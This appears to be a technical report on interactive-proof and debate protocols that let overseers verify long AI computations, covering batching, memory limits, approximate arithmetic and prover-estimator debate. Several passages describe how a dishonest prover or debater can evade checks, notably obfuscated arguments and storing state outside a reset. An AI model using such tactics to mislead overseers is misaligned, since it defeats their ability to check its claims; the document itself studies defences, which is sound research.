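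Some newer designs add depth without writing more text. A looped transformer sends its data through the same layers several times before each token. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal numbers back to its first layer, so 1,000 steps make it 1,000 times as deep. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a design that makes at most 10 passes per token, but its hidden chain of steps can still grow with the length of the text.

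### Making a long computation shallow

An overseer can check the tokens in a chain of thought in parallel, even though the model wrote them one at a time. Suppose the model chooses tokens by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely one, so that each token depends only on the text before it. If the prover gives V the whole text, V needs a proof that every token follows from the ones before it. The circuit that makes these checks has the depth of one pass through the model plus the levels needed to combine the results (14 levels for 10,000 tokens).

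V has to read the text and the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. For 27 billion weights, this takes on the order of 10^11 steps. Running the model for 10,000 tokens takes about two operations per weight per token, or 5 × 10^14 in total. V saves time because the model uses the same weights for every token. A proof about a single token would save nothing, because reading the weights takes about as long as using them once. Goldwasser and colleagues note that V can skip this reading if a trusted source supplies the value of the input's extension at the one random point V needs.

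Latent reasoning can be made shallow in the same way if the prover gives V the internal numbers from each step. V then reads a few thousand numbers per step instead of one token. Redwood Research worries about such designs because people can't follow what the model is thinking. A proof doesn't help with that, because it confirms that a particular model produced a particular record whether or not the reasoning in it is good.

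Language models suit this method because they do billions of operations for every token they write, whereas an ordinary program may do only one for every bit. In the sequential example, the full record is 2^40 bits long, which is too long for V to read. The prover can instead give V complete configurations at regular intervals. With K configurations, V reads K × 2^20 bits, and the stretches between them can run in parallel at a depth of 2^40/K. If K is 2^10, V reads 2^30 bits and the depth is also 2^30.

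This gives a statistically sound proof for the sequential example, with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that takes about n^1.5 steps, ignoring slow-growing factors. At this size, those factors remove most of the speedup. If V needs about 1,000 steps per layer, the best choice is K = 2^15, and V takes about 2^36 steps in total, which is still one-sixteenth of the steps needed to run the program. Such a verifier is also too slow to refute the hypothesis.

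Without such a record, there is probably no general way to make long computations shallow. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems in P have no low-depth circuits. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent whose actions have uncertain results. But a solution that takes many sequential steps to find can be easy to check. In the version of this problem where later rewards count for less, the prover can give V a value for every situation the agent might be in. V then checks, in parallel, that each value equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the situations that might follow.

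Goldreich gives other examples. A flow through a network is as large as possible if it equals the total capacity of some set of connections that separates the source from the destination. V can check this by adding up the capacities, however long the prover took to find the flow. Similar certificates exist for matching problems and, with some technical care, for linear programming.

An AI can therefore think for any length of time and still make a shallow claim, if it can support its conclusion with a record short enough to read and quick to check in parallel. The overseer gives up claims that have no such record. For example, an AI agent might report that it ran a large simulation for a trillion steps and that a bridge design survived. Its log would show the command and the result, and V could check in parallel that the agent's text followed from them. But the simulation itself would still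 be one long computation with a large, constantly changing memory. If the memory were small, a different kind of protocol could help.

### Approximate arithmetic

The protocol assumes exact arithmetic, but neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Existing proof systems for machine learning fix a rounding rule and prove that the prover followed it. This doesn't directly show how close the result is to the exact one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a statement about the exact result even though the prover and V both round their numbers.

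V can't simply run the usual protocol and ignore small discrepancies. In exact sum-check, a false polynomial goes undetected only if V happens to pick one of the few points where it equals the true one. If V tolerates small errors, the two polynomials only need to be close at the chosen point. A cheating prover could then shrink its error a little in each of thousands of rounds until the error is within V's tolerance.

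Das and colleagues prevent this by labelling the gates with complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and taking V's random numbers from the same circle. A polynomial that is large somewhere on the circle is unlikely to be tiny at a random point on it. If the polynomial has degree d and V chooses among N points, the probability that its size at the chosen point is at most α times its maximum is no more than d × (α^(1/d) + 1/N).

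This bound holds only on the circle, and most points on the line between two claims lie off the circle, so the usual way of merging them fails. V instead picks a random number λ from the circle and asks about the first value plus λ times the second. Because the prover has already stated both values, it can't arrange for their errors to cancel. Das and colleagues set the tolerance for each step by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output almost certainly stays large enough for V to detect at the end.

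In the resulting protocol, V always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact one, and almost always rejects an answer off by more than Δ, however powerful the prover is. There is no guarantee for answers with errors between Δ₀ and Δ. V's running time is near-linear in n, times a polynomial in the circuit's depth, the logarithm of its size and the number of bits in each number.

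The drawback is that Δ₀ has to be far smaller than Δ. The number of extra bits of accuracy the proof requires grows slightly faster than the depth, because of logarithmic factors. For a circuit the size of the shallow variant and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives about 900,000 bits, leaving out constants. For a network as deep as the largest Gemma 3 model, it gives more than ten million. AI chips typically use 16 bits or fewer, so an honest prover could not submit the answer its chip produced. It would have to redo the computation with these much longer numbers, and V would also have to calculate with them, which would use up much of the saving. A better analysis might lower the precision required, since Das and colleagues show only that this much is enough, not that it is necessary.

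Their circuits also contain only additions and multiplications. A real network uses other functions, such as exponentials. The parties would have to approximate these with polynomials, which would make the circuit deeper.

The alternative is to treat each floating-point operation as a small circuit of exact bits and apply the original protocol. This multiplies the number of gates and layers by a factor that depends on the number format, not on the network's depth. Everyone also has to agree on the order of operations, as in the software library that Arun and colleagues wrote for refereed delegation. For networks as deep as today's, this approach probably takes less computation, although the proof covers only one way of rounding.

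## How much survives if claims are limited to computations with little memory?

Single-prover proofs also work for some low-memory computations that are far too deep for the shallow-circuit protocol. In the low-memory variant of the example, T is 2^40 and nearly every step depends on the one before, but the program never stores more than S = 2^10 bits. A configuration is about as long as a sentence of text, so the prover can send V many of them.

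Small memory was useful even before anyone designed a protocol around it. A program with S bits of memory has about 2^S possible configurations. A circuit can hold a table of which configuration follows which after one step, combine the table with itself to cover two steps, then four, and reach T steps after log T rounds. The circuit is therefore shallow even when the computation is long, and V needs only near-linear time plus a polynomial in S. But the honest prover needs 2^O(S) steps to fill in the table, as Chen, Hong and colleagues note. That is far too many when S is 2^10.

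### Splitting one claim into many

The prover can avoid the table by sending K configurations at equal intervals, as in the sequential example. This splits one claim about T steps into K claims about T/K steps each, which V can check all at once with the shallow-circuit protocol.

Here V reads K × 2^10 bits and handles a depth of 2^40/K. Ignoring slow-growing factors, V takes the fewest steps, about 2^26, when K = 2^15. If V needs around 1,000 steps per layer, the minimum rises to about 2^31, still 500 times fewer than running the program. In terms of n, though, V takes about n^1.25 steps, which is not near-linear.

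To do better, V has to make the stretches shorter without reading every configuration between them. Checking a few stretches at random isn't enough, as the squaring example shows. The program there gets from 3 to 1 in eight steps. Suppose the prover claims that it gets to 5, and sends 1, 57 and 1 as the numbers after two, four and six steps. The stretches from 3 to 1, from 57 to 1 and from 1 to 5 are all correct, and only the stretch from 1 to 57 is false.

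Reingold and colleagues point out that a cheating prover can always do this, and can choose which stretch to falsify. If V checked ten of 1,000 stretches, it would catch the lie about 1% of the time. If V then split those ten and again checked only a few of the pieces, its chances would shrink further at every level.

### How batching spreads an error

Batching means proving k claims together with much less than k times the resources needed to prove one. If d of the k claims were false, V could check somewhat more than k/d random claims and probably find a false one. A batching protocol is therefore designed to turn a single false claim into many errors.

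It can do so because the program is deterministic, so each starting configuration has exactly one correct continuation. In the squaring example, the middle numbers of the four stretches must be 10, 2, 50 and 2 if the program starts each stretch from the number the prover gave. The prover sends two checksums instead of the middle numbers themselves. One is their sum and the other is their sum weighted by position, which are 64 and 172 for the correct list.

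If two different lists each differ from the correct one in at most one place, they can't share both checksums. To have the same sum, they would have to differ from each other by equal and opposite amounts in two places, and the weighted sums would then disagree. So there are only two possibilities:

- **Some list with at most one wrong number fits the checksums.** Then exactly one such list fits, and the prover is committed to it. The list must contain a false step, because no middle number makes the stretch from 1 to 57 correct. If the prover chose 16, for example, the checksums are 78 and 200, and the step from 1 to 16 is false.
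- **No such list fits.** This happens if the prover sends 65 and 172, for example. Every list that fits is then wrong in at least two of its four places, so a check of one random place has at least a 1/2 chance of finding an error.

The prover needs only 2d checksums to allow for d wrong entries instead of one, however long the list is. The numbers must be large enough to give every position a different weight, which adds a logarithmic factor.

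### Testing a table that V has not read

V still has to check that a list fits the checksums without seeing the list. If V asked for one entry, the prover could give the correct one, whether or not it fitted the checksums. An interactive proof of proximity prevents this by linking the entries V checks to a claim about the whole list.

The version used for batching goes back to a 2020 protocol by Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, adapted it to tables, where one wrong row counts as one error however many bits of it are wrong. Suppose the true table has 1,024 rows, and every table that satisfies the prover's claim differs from it in at least 32 of them. The test works roughly as follows:

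1. The shallow-circuit protocol reduces the claim to the values of the table's low-degree extension at random points. The parties use enough points that probably no table with fewer than 32 wrong rows matches all the values.
2. The prover splits the claim into one about the top half of the table and one about the bottom half.
3. V shuffles the bottom half at random, multiplies it by a random number and adds it to the top half. This gives a table with half as many rows and a matching claim about it.
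4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until 32 rows remain, and the prover sends those rows in full.

The shuffle keeps most errors in the two halves from falling in the same rows. If both halves had errors in the same 16 rows, adding them without shuffling would leave only 16 wrong rows. After a shuffle, most of the 32 errors land in different rows.

If the prover sends the true final rows, they contradict the final claim and V rejects immediately. Otherwise most of the rows it sends must be wrong, and V picks one at random. That row combines 32 rows of the original table, so V is left with a probably false claim about 32 rows instead of 1,024. The real saving is smaller because high confidence requires extra margin.

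### From batching proofs to batching computations

Reingold and colleagues first presented their protocol in 2016. They begin with a proof for short computations, use batching to extend it to computations k times as long, and repeat this step. At each stage, the prover and verifier run k proofs in parallel. The verifier sends the same random questions in all of them, and the prover sends checksums of its k answers.

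For this batching method to work, each proof has to be unambiguous, which means that at every point only one answer gives the prover a real chance of success, even if the claim is true. If several answers could succeed, the prover could change some of its answers to fit a false checksum and then defend them when V checked them. Reingold and colleagues left open whether batching works for general NP statements, which can have many valid proofs.

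In the 2016 protocol, V asks the prover to reveal parts of all k conversations, which takes at least k bits. Berger and colleagues instead have the prover use the shallow-circuit protocol to prove that the conversations fit the checksums and would all convince V. The number of bits exchanged in batching then grows only with a power of log k.

In June 2026, Chen, Hong and colleagues simplified the method by batching the computations themselves. Suppose there are k claims, each saying that the program gets from one configuration to another in t steps. Imagine a table with a row for each claim, in which each row lists configurations that divide those t steps into λ equal stretches. The protocol has four steps:

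1. **Checksums.** The prover sends checksums for every column of the table. They are long enough to identify the table if at most d of its rows are wrong.
2. **Shorter claims.** The table contains kλ claims about t/λ steps each. The parties run the whole protocol on these shorter claims. Since V doesn't have the table, it can't yet accept or reject, and gets a condition on the table instead. A table with a false stretch will almost certainly fail this condition.
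3. **Proximity test.** The prover shows that the true table is close to one that fits the checksums and meets the condition from step 2. This leaves V with about k/d rows and a new condition on them.
4. **Fewer claims.** The parties run the whole protocol again on the claims in those rows, with the new condition added.

Each run leads to further runs with fewer claims or with claims about shorter stretches of computation. When few claims remain, the prover sends their intermediate configurations in full. Once the stretches are short, the verifier checks them with the shallow-circuit protocol.

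Suppose one of the k claims is false. The true table is the one obtained by running the program from each starting configuration. If no table within d rows of the true one fits the checksums, the proximity test will probably leave V with a false condition, even without step 2. If such a table does fit, it is the only one, and the prover committed to it before step 2 began. That table has the starting and final configurations that the prover claimed. If all its stretches were correct, all k claims would be true, so at least one stretch is false. The table then almost certainly fails the condition from step 2. Either way, no table near the true one both fits the checksums and meets the condition from step 2, so the proximity test probably produces a false condition on a small number of rows.

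Each run calls two more, one on λ times as many claims, each 1/λ as long, and one on fewer claims of the same length. In Chen, Hong and colleagues' simplified analysis, the number of branches is at most a Catalan number, which also counts the ways to arrange pairs of brackets. For T = 2^40, this bound is about 2.6 × 10^21 when λ = 2, far more than T, but only 42 when λ = 2^8. However, each branch takes more work with a larger λ, because every row contains more configurations. The two effects balance when λ is around 2^√log T.

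### What the bounds mean for polynomial time

The table gives the published bounds. poly(S) means some fixed power of S, and polylog(T) means some fixed power of log T. The designer chooses the constant δ in the 2016 protocol, and a smaller δ requires more rounds. The 2026 bounds omit powers of log S and factors that depend on the desired confidence.

| Protocol | Verifier time | Honest prover time | Longest T with a polynomial-time verifier |
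|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | n·polylog(T) + T^O(δ)·poly(S) | T^(1+O(δ))·poly(S) | n^((log n)^c), for a small constant c |
| 2025 | S²·poly(n) | T·poly(n) | n^O(√(log n/log log n)) |
| 2026 | 2^O(√log T)·S² | poly(S, T) | n^O(log n) |

The papers' main advances, shown in the last column, matter little for overseeing AI because they concern computations that take more than polynomial time. At n = 2^20, ignoring the constant in the exponent, the 2026 limit is 2^400 steps. The honest prover has to run the program, and no AI could run that many steps. The researchers have a different goal, a doubly efficient version of the theorem IP = PSPACE, and problems in PSPACE can take exponentially long.

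For polynomial-time computations, whether V's time is near-linear depends mainly on how it grows with S. The 2016 protocol already has a near-linear verifier if S is at most n^σ, for some small unspecified constant σ. The 2025 bound includes an unspecified polynomial in n, so it doesn't guarantee that V saves any time. Chen, Hong and colleagues state their main results with an unspecified polynomial in S, but their detailed theorem gives S². When T is a fixed power of n, the factor 2^O(√log T) grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. V's time is therefore near-linear as long as S is at most about √n, so a question that a polynomial-time program can answer in that much memory can't be the exception in the hypothesis.

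This conclusion needs a small change to the protocol. In Chen, Hong and colleagues' version, each claim is about only two configurations, so the configurations have to include the input and are at least n bits long. To benefit from a smaller memory, the parties have to keep the input separate from the configurations, as Reingold and colleagues do, and V then spends near-linear time reading the input. The change looks straightforward, but the published proof doesn't state it explicitly.

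The low-memory variant is right at the limit, since S = 2^10 is the square root of n. The sequential example, with S = 2^20, is well past it. The next table compares V's steps in both, without constants or slow-growing factors:

| Method | S = 2^10 | S = 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | 2^40 | 2^40 |
| Splitting once and checking every stretch | 2^26 | 2^31 |
| 2026 protocol (S²) | 2^20 | 2^40 |
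| Halving debate (S log T) | about 2^15 | about 2^25 |

With S = 2^20, the 2026 protocol saves V no time, and splitting once is much better. S² is less than V's running time with one split only if S is below about the cube root of T, which is around 10,000 bits when T is 2^40. The 2026 protocol can still save time on programs that use more memory if they run long enough. For T = 2^60 and S = 2^20, S² is a million times smaller than T, although V's running time is then far from near-linear.

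The size of the factor 2^O(√log T) depends on the constant that the O hides in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the factor is 2^√40, or about 80, and V would take about 8 × 10^7 steps in the low-memory variant, 2,000 times as many as in the halving debate. A constant of 3 would raise the factor to about half a million.

The published constants are too large for the protocol to help in this example. In the published protocol, the prover sends all the configurations in full whenever there are fewer than d² claims. For T = 2^40, d is about 20 million, so the threshold is several hundred times the number of steps in the program. Batching would never start, and V would save no work. Chen, Hong and colleagues were not trying to make these constants small, so the example shows how the work grows rather than how much anyone could save today.

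### Could S² become S?

The S² comes from V's work in the proximity test. Each row of the table is about λS bits long, and the condition on the table takes a number of bits proportional to S to write down. V's running time is roughly the product of these two lengths. The messages grow only in proportion to S, so V might not need S² steps to process them. It is an open question whether about S steps would be enough.

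V can't do much better than S, however, because a proof that took much less work to check would let a machine answer the question in less memory. The same limit applies to the halving debate.

Reducing S² to S would give a near-linear verifier for every polynomial-time computation with linear memory, including the sequential example, and so answer Goldreich's question. It would not refute the hypothesis, but it would limit any remaining exceptions to questions that no polynomial-time program can answer in near-linear memory.

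An overseer who controls the machine that runs the AI can avoid the limit on memory. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, V saves the prover's state and restores it between questions, so no answer can depend on the other questions. After a one-time preparation that takes about as long as the computation, V's running time doesn't depend on the computation's size or depth. The protocol protects V only against provers that V can fully reset, so a prover that could store information outside the saved state could defeat it.

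### Two other uses of small memory

Reingold and colleagues' protocol also covers programs that toss coins, which is useful because language models often choose their next token at random. A long computation might need far too many coin tosses for V to send them all to the prover. Noam Nisan proved that a program with little memory behaves almost the same if a generator stretches about S log T truly random bits into all the coin tosses it needs. For the low-memory variant, that is about 40,000 bits. Because V picks these bits and sends them to the prover, the rest of the computation is deterministic and the prover can't choose whichever random outcome suits it.

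The same protocol extends the shallow-circuit protocol to circuits with less regular wiring. If the verifier checks the wiring using a low-memory proof, the program that lists the gates and connections can use up to n^σ bits of memory, for a small constant σ, instead of a logarithmic amount.

### How much memory does AI reasoning need?

A language model's weights count as part of the input rather than as working memory, because they stay the same while it runs. Working memory is everything the system keeps from one step to the next and can change, which depends heavily on how people build the system.

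In the most common design, the model rereads a growing context, so the final context contains all the earlier ones. V can read it once and check every token in parallel, as for any other chain of thought. V therefore doesn't need a protocol that takes S² steps. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a million-token context is 17 million bits long, and such a protocol would take about 3 × 10^14 steps.

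Suppose instead that an agent works in sessions of 10,000 tokens and, at the end of each session, replaces its context with a 1,000-token summary. The agent never holds more than about 11,000 tokens, or 190,000 bits, however many sessions it completes. Its final summary doesn't show the steps that led to it, so the agent's work as a whole is a long computation with little memory.

Even here, batching helps only in very long runs. If the prover kept the deleted text, V could read all of it and check the tokens in parallel. When S is 190,000, S² is about 3.6 × 10^10, and V could read the text of more than 200,000 sessions in that many steps. V takes longer than that just to read the weights of a model with 27 billion weights. These figures count one pass through the model as a single step, which V can check with the shallow-circuit protocol.

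Latent reasoning may suit low-memory proofs better. A model that repeatedly updates 4,096 internal numbers of 16 bits each carries 2^16 bits from step to step, so S² is about 4 × 10^9 however many steps it runs. The prover would not have to give V the numbers from every step. But this works only if the model keeps nothing else, and many designs also store values from earlier steps for later use.

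A task can also be easier to check than you would expect from its memory size. An agent that edits a billion-bit database has a very large memory, but may do billions of operations to decide on each edit. If the prover supplies a log of the edits, V can probably check them in parallel, since the log is short compared with the computation that produced it.

The difficult computations are those that change a large memory at almost every step. The bridge simulation is one of them if it repeatedly updates the stress at millions of points. A simulation that follows a single moving part for just as long may need only a few hundred bits of memory, so a low-memory proof could work for it.

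## Does the gap close if the honest prover may work harder?

Proofs for shallow or low-memory computations do not cover a program that keeps changing a large memory, such as the bridge simulation. To check such a program with one prover, an overseer could drop the requirement that the honest prover run in polynomial time. In principle this is enough for any polynomial-time program that uses near-linear memory, but the known honest provers would take far longer than any computer could run. If no program can answer a question in near-linear memory, extra work by the prover doesn't help, because no sound near-linear verifier exists.

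### An honest prover with unlimited time

Because IP = PSPACE, a prover with unlimited time can prove the result of any computation whose memory S is polynomial in n. Chen, Hong and colleagues put the honest prover's running time in the original protocol at 2^Ω(S log S), meaning at least 2 to the power of some constant times S log S. The shallow-circuit protocol later reduced this to 2^O(S).

In the sequential example, S is 2^20. With the constants set to 1, the original prover's step count would have more than six million digits, and the later prover's would have more than 300,000. The verifier V may not gain anything, because its running time includes a polynomial in S, and S² is already as large as T.

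A leaner protocol fixes V's side of this. Let f_t(x, y) be 1 if the program gets from configuration x to configuration y in t steps, and 0 otherwise. Then

> f_2t(x, y) = the sum, over all configurations z, of f_t(x, z) × f_t(z, y).

Only the true halfway configuration contributes to the sum. V doesn't need to know which one it is, because sum-check replaces the S bits of z with random numbers, one at a time. That leaves two claims about f_t, which the parties merge along a line, as in the shallow-circuit protocol. After log T halvings, V has a claim about a single step and evaluates only that step's formula. V does about S log T operations on large numbers, times a modest constant, plus one pass over the input. This is close to V's work in the halving debate, which has nearly the same structure but uses B's choices in place of the random numbers.

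So the sequential example has a sound near-linear verifier, as does every polynomial-time program with linear memory. Goldreich's open question about this class is therefore only about the honest prover's running time. The prover in the leaner protocol still has to sum terms for all 2^S configurations.

### The memory barrier

Suppose that a question has an interactive proof with a near-linear verifier. A machine can then answer the question in near-linear memory, by working out how well the best possible prover would do. This is easiest to see for public-coin protocols, in which V's messages are simply its coin tosses, as in sum-check. The possible conversations form a tree that branches at every bit, and the machine gives each point in the tree a value:

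1. At the end of a conversation, the value is 1 if V accepts and 0 if V rejects.
2. Where V tosses a coin, the value is the average of the two branches.
3. Where the prover sends a bit, the value is the larger of the two branches.

The value at the top of the tree is the best prover's chance of convincing V. It is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false, so the machine can use it to decide whether the claim is true.

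This search takes exponential time but little memory. The machine goes through the tree depth first, so it stores only one conversation at a time, with one number for each bit. For a conversation of 2^20 bits, rounding each number to 25 bits keeps the total error below 1/30, so the whole search fits in about 3 × 10^7 bits.

Some protocols keep V's coin tosses secret, so the two branches at V's turn may not be equally likely. The machine can compute their probabilities by trying every sequence of coin tosses and counting those that fit the conversation so far. Goldreich states the result for all doubly efficient proofs, whether or not the coins are public. The memory bound depends only on V's running time, so it holds even if the honest prover has unlimited computing power.

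So if P contains a question that takes, say, n^1.5 bits of memory to answer, the hypothesis is true in its more damaging form. No single-prover proof with statistical soundness could have a near-linear verifier for that question. Nobody knows whether P contains such a question. Complexity theorists have proved that P differs from the class of questions that can be answered in linear memory, but they haven't proved which of the two contains a question that the other lacks.

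Getting under the barrier does not guarantee an efficient proof either. A question may have one program that is fast but uses a lot of memory, and another that uses little memory but takes exponential time. The leaner protocol would have to use the low-memory program, for which log T can be as large as S, so V's time would rise to about S². Goldreich asks whether questions that have both a fast program and a low-memory one always have doubly efficient proofs. This is open even when the low-memory program uses only √n bits.

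### How much memory can a fast computation need?

For decades, many complexity theorists seem to have believed that some computations of t steps need nearly t bits of memory. If they were right, the barrier would apply to some questions that take only n^1.1 steps to answer. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, disproved that belief for multitape Turing machines, which keep their memory on several tapes and move along each tape one cell at a time. He showed that any such machine that runs for t steps can be simulated in memory proportional to √(t log t).

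The simulation divides the run into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the block before it and on the last few blocks that touched the same stretches of tape. Tracing these dependencies back from the final block gives a tree with about t/b levels, where each node represents roughly b bits of tape. For t = 2^40, the best b is about 6.6 million, and the tree has about 166,000 levels. A straightforward search would store b bits for every level, which comes to t bits again. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz lets the levels share memory, so each extra level needs only about log b bits. The total is around 10^7 bits, leaving out constants.

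When t is n², √(t log t) is near-linear in n, so the barrier can't affect any question that a multitape machine answers in about n² steps or fewer. It could affect a question that takes n³ steps, for which Williams's bound is slightly more than n^1.5 bits. For one-tape machines, the two-fifths-power simulation in the *OpenAI Math Collection* raises the limit from n² to n^2.5 steps.

Ordinary computers can jump to any memory address in one step, and Williams doesn't know how to extend the simulation to all programs that do this. It works if the sequence of addresses is easy to compute in advance, as when a program multiplies two matrices by the usual method. It also works for circuits, so a machine can evaluate any circuit with n² gates in near-linear memory. In the sequential example, each address depends on what the previous step wrote, but that program uses only n bits anyway. For a program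 that jumps around a much larger memory, the known general simulations save only a factor of about log t. The barrier could therefore still apply to a random-access program that takes far fewer than n² steps.

Improving √t to t^ε, for every ε above zero, would remove the barrier for all of P and, as Williams points out, would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. Such an improvement would therefore be very hard to prove, but the earlier belief about time and memory turned out to be wrong, which is a reason not to assume the improvement is impossible.

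### Polynomial overheads

Nobody can run a prover that takes 2^S steps, or even n^(log n). So in practice an honest prover can only work harder by a polynomial factor, and the hypothesis already allows for that. If a question has no doubly efficient proof, it still has none when the prover may take T² steps instead of T log T.

The size of a polynomial overhead still determines what a developer can practically run. The table shows some examples for T = 2^40 and n = 2^20, on a machine that does 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

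| Honest prover's time | Steps | Time on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| T log T | 4 × 10^13 | 44 microseconds |
| n × T | 10^18 | about 1 second |
| T² | 10^24 | 2 weeks |
| T³ | 10^36 | about 40 billion years |

Two weeks might be acceptable for one very high-stakes decision, but not for each of the millions of answers in a training run.

Careful design can greatly reduce the honest prover's work. In the foursome example, a prover that computes each message directly goes through up to 2^40 terms and may read the whole table for each, which takes about 2^60 steps. *Simple doubly-efficient interactive proof systems for locally-characterizable sets* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2017) reduces this to about 2^40, apart from logarithmic factors. In the early rounds there are many terms, but nearly all the variables are still 0 or 1, so the prover can look up most of what it needs. Later, each term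 takes more work, but there are fewer of them. For a broader class of claims, that an input meets n^c simple conditions, the paper's prover takes about n^(c+1) steps. If there are 2^40 conditions, this is the n × T row of the table.

If a single prover lacks the compute to follow the honest strategy, the only harm is that V may fail to accept true answers, just as when a prover holds back its best moves. But in a debate, V may accept a lie if the honest debater lacks the compute to refute it.

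### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly efficient debate limits the honest debater to T log T steps, but T is the length of a computation that people could check step by step. An AI may reach its conclusion by a much shorter route, using concepts that people don't have. If the AI's own reasoning takes 10^12 steps and the version that people could follow takes 10^20, writing out the second version is impractical. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing it out in full. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, the other attacks one of them, and they go on splitting until a person can judge what is left, so they write out only one path through the full argument.

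Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how debates between people in 2020 ran into the obfuscated arguments problem. Both sides knew that the dishonest debater's conclusion was false, but neither knew where the errors were. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration is the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Suppose A claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. B runs the test and knows that at least one of these subclaims is false. But B would have to factor the number to say reliably which one, and to keep doing so as A divides the ranges further. A doesn't know the factors either, and needed almost no computation to make the argument.

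Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in a real debate. B might persuade the judge that checking a proof of the primality test is much easier than finding a factorisation. Failing to find an error in the proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find factors is very weak evidence that none exist.

The physics questions in their experiments, about things like icebergs and a ball on a string, had no such easy way out. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build a false case of this kind for every one of them. The debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that this subclaim holds and supports the answer, then argues for the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After ten independent subclaims,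 the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

Honest cases in the same experiments were also long, and a single error could often invalidate them. Two had around 30 subclaims each, with less than half of the case written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to side with the honest debater. This makes it hard to ban obfuscated arguments by their appearance. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a case only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for a flaw, or so robust that only many flaws would make it wrong. They had hoped that debate with cross-examination would reach the complexity class NEXP, which includes claims with exponentially long proofs. With debaters limited to polynomial time, they expect it to reach only MA, the claims that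 a polynomial-time verifier can check from one written message.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires B to find the error. A, the prover, still breaks its case into subclaims. B, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true, and A has to show that B's probabilities are wrong. Each claim has q subclaims, and there are d levels. The debate goes as follows:

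1. A answers the question, and B gives a probability that the answer is yes. A gets a small reward, which is larger on average if B's probability favours A's answer.
2. A says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. B gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process picks one combination according to B's probabilities. The parties work out whether the main claim would be true in that case. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction that A named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. B gets the opposite of A's reward.
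5. A picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for larger rewards.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and A's final reward depends on how far B's probability was from that judgement.

A gives the evidence for the last judgement without the rest of the debate in its context, so that it can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate has taken. The protocol therefore needs some of the same isolation as cross-examination.

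Suppose A defends a false claim with 100 subclaims that all have to be true. One is false, and neither side knows which. B can answer this obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits B's view that the main claim is false, yet it gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. Whichever subclaim A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only one percentage point and A gains almost nothing.

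A dishonest B could give the same reply to an honest A whose 100 subclaims are all true. A would know that B's probabilities were too low, but could expose an error of only one percentage point. To win reliably, A needs a case that doesn't depend on every subclaim.

The paper calls this property ρ-stability. A case is ρ-stable if the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and every probability distribution over the subclaims' truth values. The case with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100, because making one random subclaim false gives each a 1% chance of being wrong but always makes the main claim wrong. If a claim needs only a majority of five subclaims and all five are true, ρ is 5/3. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error.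 The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now coauthors.

An honest A can sometimes make its case more stable by working harder. To show that a program is correct, for example, it can supply many overlapping tests, so that B's doubts about any one test matter little. But UK AISI points out that most practical computations have at least one unstable point. If A misreads the question at the start, all its later evidence may be about the wrong thing. The institute asks whether something like error correction, which makes computers reliable despite faulty parts, could make natural-language cases more stable.

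This protocol works poorly for exact computations. A claim about t steps of a program is true only if the claims about both halves are true, so ρ is 2 at each of the 40 levels in the sequential example. The reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level, so over 40 levels it shrinks by a factor of 2^40, which is as large as T. The developer would need about as many debates as the program has steps before the rewards clearly favoured the truth.

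### What the estimator has to pay

Prover-estimator debate has two main guarantees. If an honest A can answer every subclaim and its case is stable, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does. And for any strategy that A uses, there is a B that keeps A's average reward to at most

> (the share of questions that A answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as the designer likes. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable case may cost an honest A its reward but does not help a dishonest one. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium in which A commits to a strategy first and B replies nearly as well as possible. If η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and the conditions on A's cases almost always hold, A answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This is an average over questions, not an assurance about any particular answer.

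B needs more computation than A to achieve this. The theorem allows B a circuit of about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, each of which may consult A. The exponential factor is there because B has to handle all 2^q combinations of subclaims. The paper treats q as a constant and describes B's effort as comparable to A's, but the gate count is very large even for small debates.

For a majority of five subclaims at each of five levels, with ρ = 5/3 and a target of 90% correct answers (so that ε is 0.02), the formula gives about 5 × 10^12 gates, before multiplying by n. The tree has only 3,125 claims at the bottom, and checking them all would take far less computation. The formula's gate count grows more slowly than the tree, but it doesn't become the smaller number until about 50 levels, when the tree has more than 10^34 claims. As it stands, the theorem shows that B's disadvantage is limited,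 but not that a developer could supply enough computation to make up for it. A trained B might need much less, but experiments would have to establish that.

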